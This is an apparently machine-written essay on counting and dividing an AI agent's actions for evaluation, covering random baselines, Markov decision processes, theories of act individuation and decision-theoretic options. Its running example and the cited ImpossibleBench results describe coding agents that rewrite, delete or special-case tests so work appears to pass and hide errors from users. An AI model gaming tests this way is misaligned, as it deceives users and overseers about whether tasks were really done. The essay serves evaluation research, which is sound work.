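# How to Count and Divide the Actions Available to an AI Agent

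## What it means to count an agent's actions

An AI agent is a software system that works on a task by taking steps in some environment. Most current agents run on a large language model. They execute commands, edit files, click on web pages or send messages, and each step returns a result that can affect the next step. People who evaluate agents want to measure how often an agent broke a rule, whether its record differs from random behaviour, how much it could have done, and whether its choices are consistent. To measure any of these, they first have to decide what counts as one action and which alternatives the agent had, and the result can depend heavily on that decision.

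### The failing-test example

A user tells a coding agent to make a failing test pass. A test is a short program that checks whether other code gives the right output. The agent can fix the bug, edit the test to accept the faulty output, delete the test, or ask the user what to do. In this example, the test is correct and the user wants to keep it, so editing and deleting it both count as tampering.

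The evaluator wants to know how often an agent with no leanings would tamper. The usual stand-in is an agent that picks uniformly at random from the list. Two of the four entries are tampering, so the random agent tampers half the time.

A colleague now lists the commands the agent can type. The agent can delete the file with the shell's remove command, the version-control system's remove command, or a line of Python, so deletion takes up three entries instead of one. The list now has six entries, and four of them are tampering. The random agent tampers two thirds of the time with this list, compared with half the time with the list of four, although nothing about the agent, the code or the user has changed. If a real agent tampers in 60 runs out of 100, it tampers more often than chance on the list of four and less often than chance on the list of six.

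Other lists give other baselines:

| How the evaluator lists the alternatives | Entries | Tampering entries | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven different patches for the bug, ask, edit, delete | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Fix, ask, tamper by any means | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Fix, ask, edit, delete | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Fix, ask, edit, delete by any of three commands | 6 | 4 | 67% |

In general, the baseline is the number of tampering entries divided by the total number of entries. An evaluator can make it any fraction p/q strictly between 0 and 1 by splitting the actions into 2p ways of tampering and 2(q − p) ways of doing something else.

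Researchers use baselines of this kind. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compares trained game-playing agents with a policy that picks uniformly among 15 listed actions, of which only 4 to 11, depending on the game, have distinct effects. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) compares its models with a policy that picks valid actions at random and makes a costly query half the time. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour and subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess.

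Agents also tamper with tests in practice. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, and told agents to follow the written task. An agent could then pass only by a shortcut, such as rewriting the test or adding code that recognises the test and returns the result needed to pass. GPT-5 passed 54% of the time on the harder of the two sets of tasks, in the version where the tests contradicted one another.

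### What happened, what could have happened, and what to list separately

Evaluators ask three different questions under the heading of counting actions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

*How many actions did the agent perform?* A performed action is something an agent did at a particular time, so this question is about the record of what happened. Suppose the agent tries to delete the test, gets a permission error, tries again with higher privileges and succeeds. The log holds two tool calls, and an evaluator might report two attempts, one deletion or one incident of tampering. By running the successful command, the agent deleted a file, made the test suite pass and misled the user. Philosophers disagree about whether that is one action under three descriptions or three actions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out the rival theories.

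An option is one of the mutually exclusive things an agent could do at a point of choice. The agent performs at most one of them, so a log of its actions will not show the rest. *An Ontological Model of User Preferences* (2023) gives the example of a person choosing between coffee and tea when nobody has prepared either. Both options are hypothetical, since there is no actual cup that "coffee" or "tea" could refer to. Anyone counting options therefore has to specify what the agent could have done and justify that list.

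One ground for counting an action is a rule about feasibility. In a small grid world in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, a move is feasible if it keeps the agent inside the grid. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) calls an action admissible in a state if executing it there changes the state. Under that rule, asking the user in the failing-test example is admissible if the state includes the conversation, but not if it consists only of the files, because asking doesn't change them.

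Doing nothing raises a similar difficulty. The four-entry list leaves it out, and adding it as a fifth entry lowers the random baseline to 40%. Toy environments usually include an explicit "no operation" action, but in the real world "doing nothing is not so well defined", as DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna said on AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast. For example, a coding agent that stops and reports failure makes no change to the code but does send a message.

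The options an agent is given can greatly change what it does. Zhong and colleagues reran their test but let an agent that noticed an error in the task submit a fixed phrase to call for a human, which ended the run. The cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. These are models from 2025, and the extra option is not the only possible cause. The agents were also told when to use the phrase, and on a different set of tasks a change of wording alone moved GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. Still, cheating rates measured with and without the option to call for a human are different quantities.

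*Which differences between options deserve a separate entry?* Two evaluators can agree on everything the agent did and could have done, yet disagree about whether three ways of deleting a file count as one entry or three. The list of four and the list of six differ in this way. Options can be split more finely or grouped more broadly, with no natural place to stop. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people plan at levels from small muscle movements up to the bare idea of doing something. A coding agent's behaviour can likewise be divided into characters, commands, edits or whole strategies.

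People can also differ on what an entry in a list of actions covers. *Language-based Decisions* (2021) considers two decision-makers who share the same values and beliefs about uncertain events but rank actions differently, because they assume different default ways of carrying out the action. "Edit the test" might mean correcting a typing error to one of them and removing the check to the other.

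### Partitions and their grain

A partition divides possibilities into classes that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Its grain is how finely it divides them. A finer grain splits classes that a coarser one keeps together. The list of six has a finer grain than the list of four because it splits deletion and leaves the other entries unchanged.

Strictly, the list of four is not yet a partition. The entries overlap, because an agent can both fix the bug and delete the test, and the list is incomplete, because the agent can do none of the four. One solution is to count only the first thing the agent does and add an entry for stopping. Another is to list whole courses of action. The agent either fixes the bug or does not, either asks or does not, and leaves, edits or deletes the test. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, which do not overlap. The agent tampers in 8 of them, so the random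 baseline is again two thirds, this time without any duplicate commands.

An action space is the set of options that an evaluator or designer assigns to an agent. In benchmarks, it can range from a handful of tool calls to every valid statement in a programming language. A nominal action is an action as the interface lists it, such as a key, a command or a tool call, regardless of its effect. The three deletion commands are three nominal actions, but whether they also count as three options depends on the grain, or how finely the actions are divided.

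### Preferences, utilities and Markov decision processes

A preference is a ranking of one thing over another, and a utility is a number that represents such a ranking. In *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, an agent weakly prefers one action to another exactly when the first leads to a state with at least as high a utility as the state the second leads to. When results are uncertain, the agent's expected utility for an option is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. An observer can attribute utilities to an agent without making any claim about its inner workings. A typical example is the theorem in *Language-based Decisions*, which shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain constraints, an observer can represent the agent as if it were maximising expected utility.

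Most formal work on artificial agents uses a model called a Markov decision process. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, the model has four parts:

- a set S of states that the environment can be in;
- a set A of actions that the agent can take;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which attaches a number to each such step.

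In the failing-test example, suppose that a state records the contents of all files, that an attempt to fix the bug works with probability 0.7, and that editing or deleting the test always works. The designer gives a reward of 1 when no test fails and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 for attempting a fix and 1 for either kind of tampering, so an agent trained to maximise this reward would learn to tamper. The user would rank the results differently, and the preferences an observer could infer from the trained agent's behaviour may match neither the designer's reward nor the user's ranking.

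The action set A is an input to the model, and the definition allows a designer to list one action three times under different names. The duplicates don't change the best achievable reward, but they make a uniformly random policy choose that action more often. They can therefore go unnoticed in work that looks only at the best behaviour, and cause trouble once somebody computes a random-policy baseline.

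Whether commands count as the same action also depends on what the model's states record. If the states record only the files in the working folder, the three deletion commands have identical transition probabilities. Only the version-control command marks the deletion for inclusion in the next saved version. If the states include that mark, the command's transition probabilities differ from those of the other two.

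Action sets may also be continuous, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, in which case the actions can't be counted one by one. A designer who wants a random baseline for a car's speed has to choose a scale on which to sample uniformly. Sampling speed uniformly gives a different baseline rate of speeding than sampling travel time uniformly over a fixed distance.

### What "without normative or preference assumptions" could mean

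A normative assumption is an assumption about what somebody ought to do. Dividing an agent's options without normative assumptions, or any assumptions about preferences, would be convenient because people with different values could then accept the same count. But "without normative assumptions" is ambiguous, and a method can satisfy one reading and fail another.

**Without the evaluator's values.** On this reading, the division may not depend on what the evaluator, or the people the evaluator speaks for, regard as good, bad or permitted. A single entry for "tamper by any means" fails this condition because it groups editing with deleting on the grounds that both are wrong. Even applying the label takes a judgement, since changing a test is often ordinary work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents had written for slow code and that projects had accepted. The agents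 changed at least one test file in 472 of the 1,259 fixes (37%), and only 3 of those 472 removed test cases, though reviewers may have rejected worse ones.

*FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, uses a rubric to judge case by case whether an edit weakens a test. In one task, the correct repair removes an error message from a mathematics library. The old test expected that error, so an agent is right to rewrite the test, and the rubric does not count this as weakening it, though the same edit could be cheating in another task.

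Deciding which entries are tampering is separate from deciding how many entries there are. The evaluator and the colleague agree that deletion is wrong, but they still get one half and two thirds. Any rate of misconduct requires a norm that defines misconduct, but whether the list of alternatives also requires a norm is a separate question.

A division made **without the agent's preferences** must not depend on what the agent wants or what it treats as different. An evaluator who merges the three deletion commands because the agent is indifferent between them breaks this condition, even without using their own values. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent is indifferent. If it uses the shell command nine times in ten, it might prefer that command or only have a habit from its training data.

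Testing whether an agent's preferences are consistent can also become circular, because an evaluator who may split an option whenever the agent seems to treat it differently in different cases will never find an inconsistency. Suppose the agent chooses fixing over asking, asking over editing, and editing over fixing. These choices look like a cycle, but the cycle disappears if the evaluator counts "asking when the alternative was editing" and "asking when the alternative was fixing" as two options.

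The most demanding reading excludes both sources. The obvious candidate is to divide options by their effects, merging two commands when they leave the files in the same condition. This doesn't appeal directly to anyone's wishes, but someone has still chosen to record the contents of files and ignore the time of deletion, the command history and the mark in the version-control system. That choice determines the outcome set, the list of results treated as different in the model, and it needs some reason behind it.

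In her interview, Krakovna touches on this difficulty for impact measures, which score how much an agent changes its surroundings. She thought it "probably not possible" for such a measure to be both useful and independent of human values. In one example, which she discussed with some reservations, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water was ordinary, but the spill matters if the water was special, and the measure needs information about human preferences to distinguish the two cases. Her doubt concerns human values, so it bears on the first and third readings. It doesn't settle whether an evaluator willing to use human values could divide the options without knowing what the agent prefers.

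## Philosophical arguments about how many actions were performed

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how many actions a person performs when one movement has several results. Their standard example comes from a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. He does all this by moving his hand once, so there are five true descriptions of what he did. He may have performed one action, five, or some number in between.

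How many actions someone performed can matter outside philosophy, for example in criminal sentencing. *Actions and Other Events* (Pfeifer, 1989) repeats a case that the philosopher Monroe Beardsley found in a newspaper. A New Jersey woman who had shot her boyfriend received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the two kinds of possession could deserve separate punishments if they were not distinct actions. An evaluator faces a similar question when one command from an AI agent breaks several rules.

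Suppose that a user asks a coding agent to get a project's tests to pass. The transcript shows a single command:

- At 14:00 the agent runs a command that deletes a file. The file contains the only test that exposes a certain error, along with some settings that the program needs.
- At 14:05 the tests run and report no failures, so the error is now hidden.
- At 14:10 the agent's session ends.
- At 02:00 the nightly build, the process that assembles the program from its files, fails because the settings are missing.

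The agent ran a command, deleted a file, hid an error and broke the build. Philosophers developed their theories of action for people, and most of these theories require an agent that can act intentionally. The counts below assume that an agent built on a language model can do so, but whether it can is a separate question.

### One action under several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who moves his arm up and down, operates a pump, replenishes a house's water supply and poisons the people inside. She asked whether he performs four actions or one, and answered that he performs one. In those circumstances, moving his arm with his fingers round the pump handle is operating the pump, which is replenishing the water supply, which is poisoning the household. Each description takes in wider circumstances than the one before. *How Many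 Theories of Act Individuation Are There?* (Ulatowski, 2008) explains that Anscombe also wanted to show how the man's intentions fit together. Each description gives the means to the next, so we can speak of four intentions or of one, the last in the series.

Davidson reached the same count from a theory of events. He held that actions are events, and he proposed that two descriptions pick out the same event if and only if the events they describe have exactly the same causes and effects. He later gave up this test and distinguished events by their place and time.

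Davidson holds that the event is a bodily movement, since "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." Its consequences only supply further descriptions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "accordion effect", a name from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The man alerted the prowler unintentionally, but this was still his action because the same movement was intentional under the description "flipping the switch".

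On this view, the transcript contains one action with four descriptions. A software agent has no body in the ordinary sense, so the nearest equivalent of a bodily movement is issuing the command.

An evaluator who accepts this view will not add an action for each new description, but still has to decide where one action ends and the next begins. Maher's *Action individuation* (2011) opens with a joke from the Woody Allen film *Bananas*, in which the hero recalls that his parents hit him only once in his childhood. They started on 23 December 1942 and stopped in the late spring of 1944. The same difficulty arises when the agent tries to delete a test, gets a permission error and tries again, because the two attempts could be counted as one action or two.

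The main objections to the one-action view come from the American philosopher Alvin Goldman. One of them turns Davidson's own test against him. Suppose Smith kills Jones by pulling the trigger of a gun. Then the argument runs:

1. Smith's pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire.
2. Smith's killing Jones did not cause the gun to fire.
3. So the pulling of the trigger has an effect that the killing lacks.
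4. Events with different effects are different events, so the pulling of the trigger is not the killing.

Goldman also argued from causes. Jones had insulted Smith, and the insult helps explain the killing in a way that it does not help explain the firing of the gun.

The argument depends on its second step. Pfeifer, who defends the one-action view, notes that critics usually support this step by saying that "the killing caused the gun to fire" sounds odd or seems false. It does sound odd, but perhaps only because "killing" implies a death that comes after the shot. The act that turned out to be a killing did cause the gun to fire. Some defenders reply instead that one event causes another only under certain descriptions. Ulatowski objects that this would make causation depend on language, which is a serious drawback of defending the one-action view this way.

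Another of Goldman's objections concerns the word "by". The man turned on the light by flipping the switch, but he did not flip the switch by turning on the light, nor did he turn on the light by turning on the light. In contrast, if a is identical with b, then b is identical with a, and everything is identical with itself. Goldman concluded that flipping the switch and turning on the light cannot be the same act. But "by" may connect two descriptions rather than two events. It explains how a movement of the hand came to be a turning on of the light, and this explanation can run in one direction even if there was only one movement. Ulatowski, who does not defend the one-action view, is also inclined to think that this objection fails.

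### One act for each property

In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Goldman proposed a much larger count. He began with act-types, which are properties such as signalling for a turn or killing George. An act-token occurs when a particular agent exemplifies one of these properties at a particular time. Act-tokens are the same act if and only if they share the same agent, property and time. Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, so a man who does both performs two acts.

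Goldman did not treat these acts as unrelated. He held that one act can generate another, and he distinguished four ways in which this happens. All of them can occur in the transcript, with a few added details:

- **Causal generation.** An act has an effect, and the further act consists in causing that effect. Running the command makes the file disappear, so it generates deleting the file.
- **Conventional generation.** A rule makes one act count as another. In Ulatowski's example, a train conductor extends his arm and thereby signals the fireman to slow down. If the project's rules forbid removing a test without review, deleting the file generates a violation.
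- **Simple generation.** The circumstances are enough without a rule. If the agent told the user earlier that it would keep every test, deleting the file generates doing the opposite of what it said.
- **Augmentation generation.** The further act adds a manner or a circumstance, as when deleting the file generates deleting it quickly.

The number of acts rises fast. Goldman considers someone who drives a nail into a wall with four blows. Each swing of the hand generates a swing of the hammer, which generates driving the nail a little way in. That is three acts per blow, or twelve in all. The four swings of the hand also make up one larger act, which generates the larger act of swinging the hammer four times, which generates driving the nail into the wall. These three larger acts bring the total to fifteen, counting only the properties just named.

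The transcript therefore contains at least four acts, and more if the evaluator adds the violation, the broken assurance and the speed. Ulatowski objects that the number has no upper limit, so nobody could count the acts an agent performed at any one time. The practical problem for an evaluator is that the total depends on how many properties somebody thinks of listing, much as the random baseline depended on how many deletion commands the colleague listed.

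Goldman can reply that generation gives the acts a structure, which he called an act-tree. All the acts in a tree start from a basic act, one that the agent does not perform by doing something else. An evaluator who counts trees finds one in the transcript, the same count that Anscombe and Davidson would give. Ulatowski points out that Davidson's and Goldman's theories match closely: Davidson's action corresponds to Goldman's basic act, a description of the action to an act-token, and a set of descriptions to an act-tree.

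For reasons like this, the philosopher Carl Ginet judged in 1990 that the dispute was hardly more than verbal and that little else depended on it. Ordinary usage may not settle it either, since Ulatowski found in a survey that people's answers seemed to vary with whether the consequences were good or bad. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby offers wording that fits both counts. When Mary turns on a light by flipping a switch, she performs one action but does two things. An evaluator can likewise report that the agent performed one action and did four things, and these figures conflict only if the report uses the word "actions" for both.

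### Larger acts with smaller acts as parts

Ginet held a position between these two, as did Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher who wrote on the question in the 1970s. Thomson described a view on which a killing is not the same act as a shooting, but is the same act as a killing by shooting or a killing with a gun. Most versions of the position explain this by treating what Davidson regards as an effect of the action as part of a larger action.

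In Ginet's version, an action consists of a central volition, or act of will, together with consequences and circumstances. Raising a hand includes the volition and the hand going up. If someone offends a colleague by voting against a proposal, offending the colleague includes both the vote and the colleague taking offence. Describing the manner of a movement does not add a new action. Lifting a leg and lifting it slowly are one action for Ginet but two for Goldman.

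On this view, the transcript contains four overlapping acts. Running the command is part of deleting the file, and deleting the file is part of both hiding the error and breaking the build. Deleting the file quickly is not a fifth act. An evaluator who adds up the four overstates how often the agent acted, because each includes the same command.

Maher objects that the middle position needs a principled basis for treating some descriptions as the same action and others as different actions. He finds Ginet's criteria ad hoc, as if their only purpose were to avoid the problems of the rival views. A partial answer is that breaking the build includes an event that deleting the file does not, the failure at 02:00, whereas adding "quickly" to a description brings in no further event. But Ginet also counts circumstances as parts of an action. For him, raising a hand just after the chair asks for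 votes against includes the chair's question. By the same reasoning, deleting the file just after the user mentioned it would include the user's remark, and the evaluator could again add actions by thinking of more circumstances.

### When a killing takes place

A further puzzle affects all three counts. If A kills B by poisoning him, it is hard to deny that the killing is the poisoning. But a killing implies a death, and B may die long after the poisoning. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) recalls introducing this puzzle in print in a 1969 paper.

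Bennett (1973), in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, describes a duel in which A shoots B at dawn and B dies of the wound at dusk. At noon B has been shot but not killed, so the shooting and the killing seem distinct. Yet A does nothing more to B after dawn, and could even have died at that moment from B's bullet. In real cases the delay can be much longer. Silver (2018), in *The vague time of a killing*, cites James Brady, who was wounded in the 1981 attempt to assassinate President Reagan and died of the wound 33 years later. His death was ruled a homicide.

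Suppose A shoots B at dawn and B dies at dusk. If the killing is the shooting, A killed B many hours before B died. If the killing includes the death as a part, it lasts until dusk, and A may be dead for most of it. Irving Thalberg, who also divided actions into parts, faced this problem with the example of a prime minister who presses a button to launch missiles that strike four hours later. If lightning kills the prime minister before then, he seems to go on killing people after his own death. Thalberg could reply that the prime minister accomplishes more as events unfold without doing anything more. Goldman does not equate the shooting with the killing, but he gives every act a time, so he still has to say when the killing happened.

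Bennett's solution is that A performed one action, which was a shooting at dawn and became a killing at dusk. An event can acquire a characteristic after it is over. For example, Richard Wagner's mother gave birth to him in 1813. Her act became the birth of the composer of *Parsifal* only when he composed that opera, around 1880, but nobody would say that the birth took place in 1880. Bennett also finds support in the law, since prosecutors may charge A with assault and change the charge to homicide when B dies.

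Bennett admits that the solution has the awkward consequence that at noon the killing of B has already occurred, although B has not yet been killed. Silver also reports that the philosopher Lawrence Lombard accused Bennett of confusing "unless" with "until". There is no killing unless B dies, but it doesn't follow that there is no killing until B dies.

Other philosophers have stopped looking for an exact time for the killing. Silver argues that several events could be "the killing" and that the meaning of the verb does not determine which one is. *When Did the Killing Occur?* argues that we can locate killings in time, but less precisely than shootings. Davidson eventually abandoned his first answer too.

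The broken build has the same structure as the duel. If breaking the build is the same event as running the command, the agent broke the build at 14:00, twelve hours before the build failed. If the failure is part of the act, the agent was still breaking the build long after its session had ended. The choice affects any tally by date and any evaluation that stops recording at midnight. Bennett's account suggests a workable rule of dating the action to when the command was run and revising its label when the consequences arrive. The number of actions for that day then stays at one, while the number of build-breaking actions rises from zero to one the next morning.

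### Intentions, circumstances and norms

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright held that the agent's intention determines what the action was. As Ulatowski reads him, Oedipus killed a traveller and married Jocasta, but killing his father and marrying his mother were not actions of his, because he intended neither. Likewise, if the coding agent meant to delete the file and hide the error but did not know that the build needed the settings, breaking the build is not one of its actions. Dividing actions this way requires knowing what the agent was trying to do, which a log of commands may not show. It also leaves unclear how to classify harm that an agent causes by accident.

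*Counting Actions* (1980), a dissertation from the University of Virginia, begins by defending Davidson against Goldman and Thomson but ends by rejecting all three. Each of them assumes that the number of actions does not depend on context. The dissertation argues that the concept of an action has no built-in divisions, and that circumstances determine whether an agent performed one action or two. On this view, the transcript alone does not settle how many actions the agent performed. An engineer who has to restore the project may count one, because there is one command to undo, while a reviewer checking the agent's conduct may count deleting the test and hiding the error from the user as two.

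This position fits how people use counts, but it makes totals from different contexts hard to compare. It doesn't imply that the count depends on norms. Circumstances can include plain facts, such as whether the agent paused between two steps, and an engineer can count for a purpose that involves no judgement about what the agent ought to have done.

Maher points out that philosophers had concentrated on whether the man's flipping of the switch and his alerting of the prowler are the same action. They could agree about that and still disagree about what makes actions the same or different. He answers that actions differ in their normative function, meaning what licenses them and what they license or require in turn.

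His model is a hit in baseball. Martin can make a hit only because he is the batter. A fan who ran onto the field and struck the ball would not have made one. Once Martin makes a hit, he may and should run to first base, and the other team should try to get him out. The hit changes what people should do, whether or not they do it. If Martin collapsed instead of running, he would still have made a hit.

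Maher then extends the account to actions outside games. He argues that an action is an event for which an agent is responsible, and that to be responsible is to be open to questions, praise or blame. Even when Elizabeth idly lifts her arm on the couch, she has the authority to move it, and other people may then ask her why she did. So every action changes somebody's normative position, and Maher holds that it could not have been the same action without that change.

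Maher's account gives three or four actions for the transcript. Hiding the error entitles the user to an explanation, breaking the build obliges somebody to repair it, and deleting the file requires permission to remove it. Running the command may be a fourth action if using the command line requires separate permission, or it may have the same function as deleting the file. Maher leaves open a similar question, whether Martin's hitting the pitch is the same action as his hitting the ball. If a software agent cannot be responsible for anything, the count is zero, because by Maher's definition the agent performs no actions.

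### Whether Maher's argument shows that norms are needed

Even if Maher is right that every action has a normative function, it doesn't follow that this function distinguishes one action from another. He raises the difficulty himself with diamonds, which have owners and prices but differ in their physical structure. He answers that actions, unlike diamonds, have their normative features essentially. But a feature can be essential to each of two things without distinguishing them.

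Martin makes two similar hits in the same game, and each turns a batter into a runner. Maher says that their functions still differ, because each belongs to a particular stage of a particular game. That makes them two actions, but the stage of the game distinguishes them, and an observer could identify it from the time and the sequence of pitches. In a note, Maher allows that movement, place, time and speed might be enough to individuate a hit. An observer could then count the hits correctly without using the norms, though the norms would still explain why those features matter.

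Maher's comparison with the older theories also doesn't produce a count that only norms could supply. He imagines a chess player, David, who moves his rook and thereby irritates his coach. Maher counts two actions because the move changes the state of the game, while the irritation changes the relationship between player and coach. Goldman and Ginet would also count two, Goldman by properties and Ginet by parts. Maher objects that they would struggle to explain normative functions in terms of causes or times, but this is a criticism of their explanations and doesn't change their totals.

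Norms are harder to avoid when a rule defines the kind of act, as the rules of baseball define a hit and rules about access define an unauthorised deletion. Goldman's category of conventional generation already allowed for this, since it counts a rule among the facts that make an arm movement a signal. But a person can apply a rule without endorsing it. An evaluator can read a project's permissions and record that the agent broke one, even if the evaluator thinks it pointless. Maher also takes no position on whether norms can ultimately be explained in non-normative terms.

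His argument therefore supports norms as one useful basis for dividing actions, and as a necessary one for acts defined by rules. It doesn't show that an evaluator must use norms to count commands or deleted files, or that any norms an evaluator uses must be the evaluator's own values.

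## Decision-theoretic arguments about which options an agent has

To judge whether an agent chose well, an evaluator needs to know which options the agent had. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, but this rule only compares options that somebody has already listed. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states the rule for "a set of options constituting a decision problem".

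The formula for expected utility can't produce the list of an agent's options. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that it assigns a value to any proposition, meaning anything that can be true or false. "Someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago" has a very high expected utility, and adding "and paid $10,000 into my account" raises it further. Nobody ought to bring these things about, because nobody can. There may also be no highest-ranked proposition. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, adds that we couldn't predict a rational agent's choice from complete knowledge of its beliefs and desires unless we also knew its options.

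Philosophers usually want a list of options to meet four requirements:

- **Ability.** The agent can make each option true. Otherwise the theory might tell someone at a fork in the road to take off and fly.
- **Cover.** For everything the agent can do, some option leads to it.
- **Exclusion.** The agent can't take two options at once. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, explains why this matters. If an agent's worst option is to do A and its best is to do A and B together, the theory tells it both to avoid A and to do A.
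- **Certainty.** An option contains nothing the agent is unsure of. Suppose you find a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. "Eat a blueberry" is not an option, because its expected utility leaves out the risk of poisoning.

None of these requirements refers to what the agent wants or what the evaluator values. If they picked out a single list of options, an evaluator could divide them without assuming anything about either.

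### Lewis's partition and the crossing of the Rubicon

*Causal decision theory* (Lewis, 1981) gives a definition that seems to pick out such a list. An agent's options are propositions about how it acts, and together they form a partition. The agent can make any one of them true at will, but nothing more specific. How finely the options are divided therefore depends on what the agent can control. If a coding agent can choose between three commands for deleting a test, "delete the test" is too coarse to be an option, because the agent can also choose which command to use.

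In the blog post *What are our options?*, Schwarz gives a counterexample to Lewis's definition of an option. Suppose I can raise my hand at will. Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, and I can't change that. So by raising my hand, I also make it true that I raise my hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This conjunction is more specific than "I raise my hand", so by Lewis's definition "I raise my hand" is not an option. The same goes for keeping my hand down. Every option would have to include Caesar's crossing, so the options would leave out the possibilities in which he never crossed and would not form a partition.

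Schwarz thinks Lewis's definition goes wrong by ignoring what the agent knows. Suppose raising my hand in a quiz means betting that Caesar crossed the river, and I'm unsure whether he did. An option that includes the crossing makes the bet look certain to win. Schwarz rejects a different objection, that raising a hand does nothing to make Caesar cross, because "I raise my hand" also includes a fact I did not bring about, that I have a hand.

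Schwarz's first repair was to exclude any option that implies a fact the agent can't change and isn't certain of. He later found a problem with it, which he describes in *What are our options? (again)*. Bob is looking at a button that he suspects is a light switch, and it is one. There are four possibilities:

| | The button is a light switch | The button is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Bob presses it | 1 | 2 |
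| Bob doesn't press it | 3 | 4 |

The natural partition follows the rows, dividing Bob's options into pressing the button and not pressing it. But Bob can also make it true that he presses the button if and only if it is a light switch (1 or 4), or that he presses it if and only if it isn't (2 or 3). The repair allows these diagonal options because they are mutually exclusive, cover every case, and don't imply that the button is a light switch.

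The two partitions can imply opposite recommendations. Suppose Bob is 80% confident that the button is a light switch. Turning on the light is worth 10 to him, pressing any other kind of button sets off an alarm worth −50, and not pressing is worth 0. With the natural partition, pressing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, so Bob should not press. With the diagonal partition, pressing exactly if the button is a light switch yields 10 if it is one and 0 if it isn't, while pressing exactly if it isn't a light switch yields 0 and −50 in those cases. The first option is better, and because the button is in fact a light switch, Bob carries it out by pressing. Both partitions have two options, so evaluators who agree on the number of options can still disagree about what the agent should do.

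### The hiker at the creek

Hedden describes a hiker, Jane, who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to cross it but seriously doubts that she can. Crossing has the highest expected utility of the things she can do, but this expected utility leaves out the possibility of trying and failing, which has probability zero given that she crosses. Hedden holds that she is not irrational if she turns back, so crossing can't be one of her options.

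He then imagines Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires and is at a similar creek, but cannot cross it. If options depended on actual abilities, Jane ought to cross and Twin Jane ought to go home, although neither could tell which of them she was. Hedden concludes that agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He also requires that an agent can take each of its options and believes that it can.

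Hedden argues that decisions satisfy all of these conditions. On his view, Jane's options are decisions, such as deciding to cross, to look for an easier place upstream, or to turn back. He relies partly on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that people can decide on anything unless they believe that the decision would be ineffective. If Bratman is right, an agent's beliefs determine which decisions it can make.

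When Hedden considers defining options by ability, he requires a maximal set of mutually exclusive propositions, meaning that nothing else the agent can bring about is incompatible with all of them. He notes in a footnote that an agent may have several such sets, because we can divide its abilities more or less finely. In the failing-test example, "delete the test" and "don't delete it" form one maximal set. Splitting deletion into three commands gives another. Both sets are mutually exclusive and maximal, so these conditions don't determine how finely to divide the agent's options.

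Decisions can also be more or less specific, so treating options as decisions does not avoid this problem. An agent might decide to delete the test and leave the method open, or decide to delete it with a particular command. Hedden says we should read "decides to do A" as "decides only to do A", which makes these different decisions. An evaluator who follows him would have to list the general decision and the three specific ones separately, if the agent can make all four.

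Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, also worries about actions that may fail. Suppose someone offers you $10 to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 to wiggle your right one, which is currently paralysed. If the options are the wiggles themselves, the right finger is the better choice because $100 is more than $10, however unlikely the finger is to recover. If the options are attempts, and the right finger has a 5% chance of working, trying to wiggle it is worth $5, so the left finger is the better choice.

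Pollock doesn't think that decisions or attempts solve the problem in general. Deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife, even if she would enjoy the campaign, and he considers the effects of the decision irrelevant to whether he should run. Schwarz thinks such effects can matter, since an anxious person may reasonably make a decision just to stop worrying. Attempts raise a different problem, because it is sometimes impossible even to try. If you believe that a wooden block has burned to ashes, nothing you do would count as trying to paint it red.

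Pollock therefore evaluates policies of the form "try to do A if you can try". His measure is:

expected utility of A = P(can try A) × [value of trying A − value of doing nothing, given that one can try A]

For example, suppose you receive $10 whatever you do. Action A would add $10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Action B would add $1 for certain. A scores 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and B scores 1 × (11 − 10) = 1, so you should choose A. The formula handles failure well, but it does not determine how to divide the alternatives, which Pollock takes as given. "Doing nothing" in his formula means doing none of the alternatives in the set, so an evaluator who adds one can change what doing nothing means.

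### Bodily movements as options

Koon argues that Hedden's conditions can't all be true. His argument concerns an agent with an exact mental duplicate:

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be a duplicate in the same mental state who dies immediately afterwards.
2. The duplicate can't take any option, because even making a decision takes time.
3. If options require ability, the duplicate has no options.
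4. If agents in the same mental state have the same options, the original agent has no options either.

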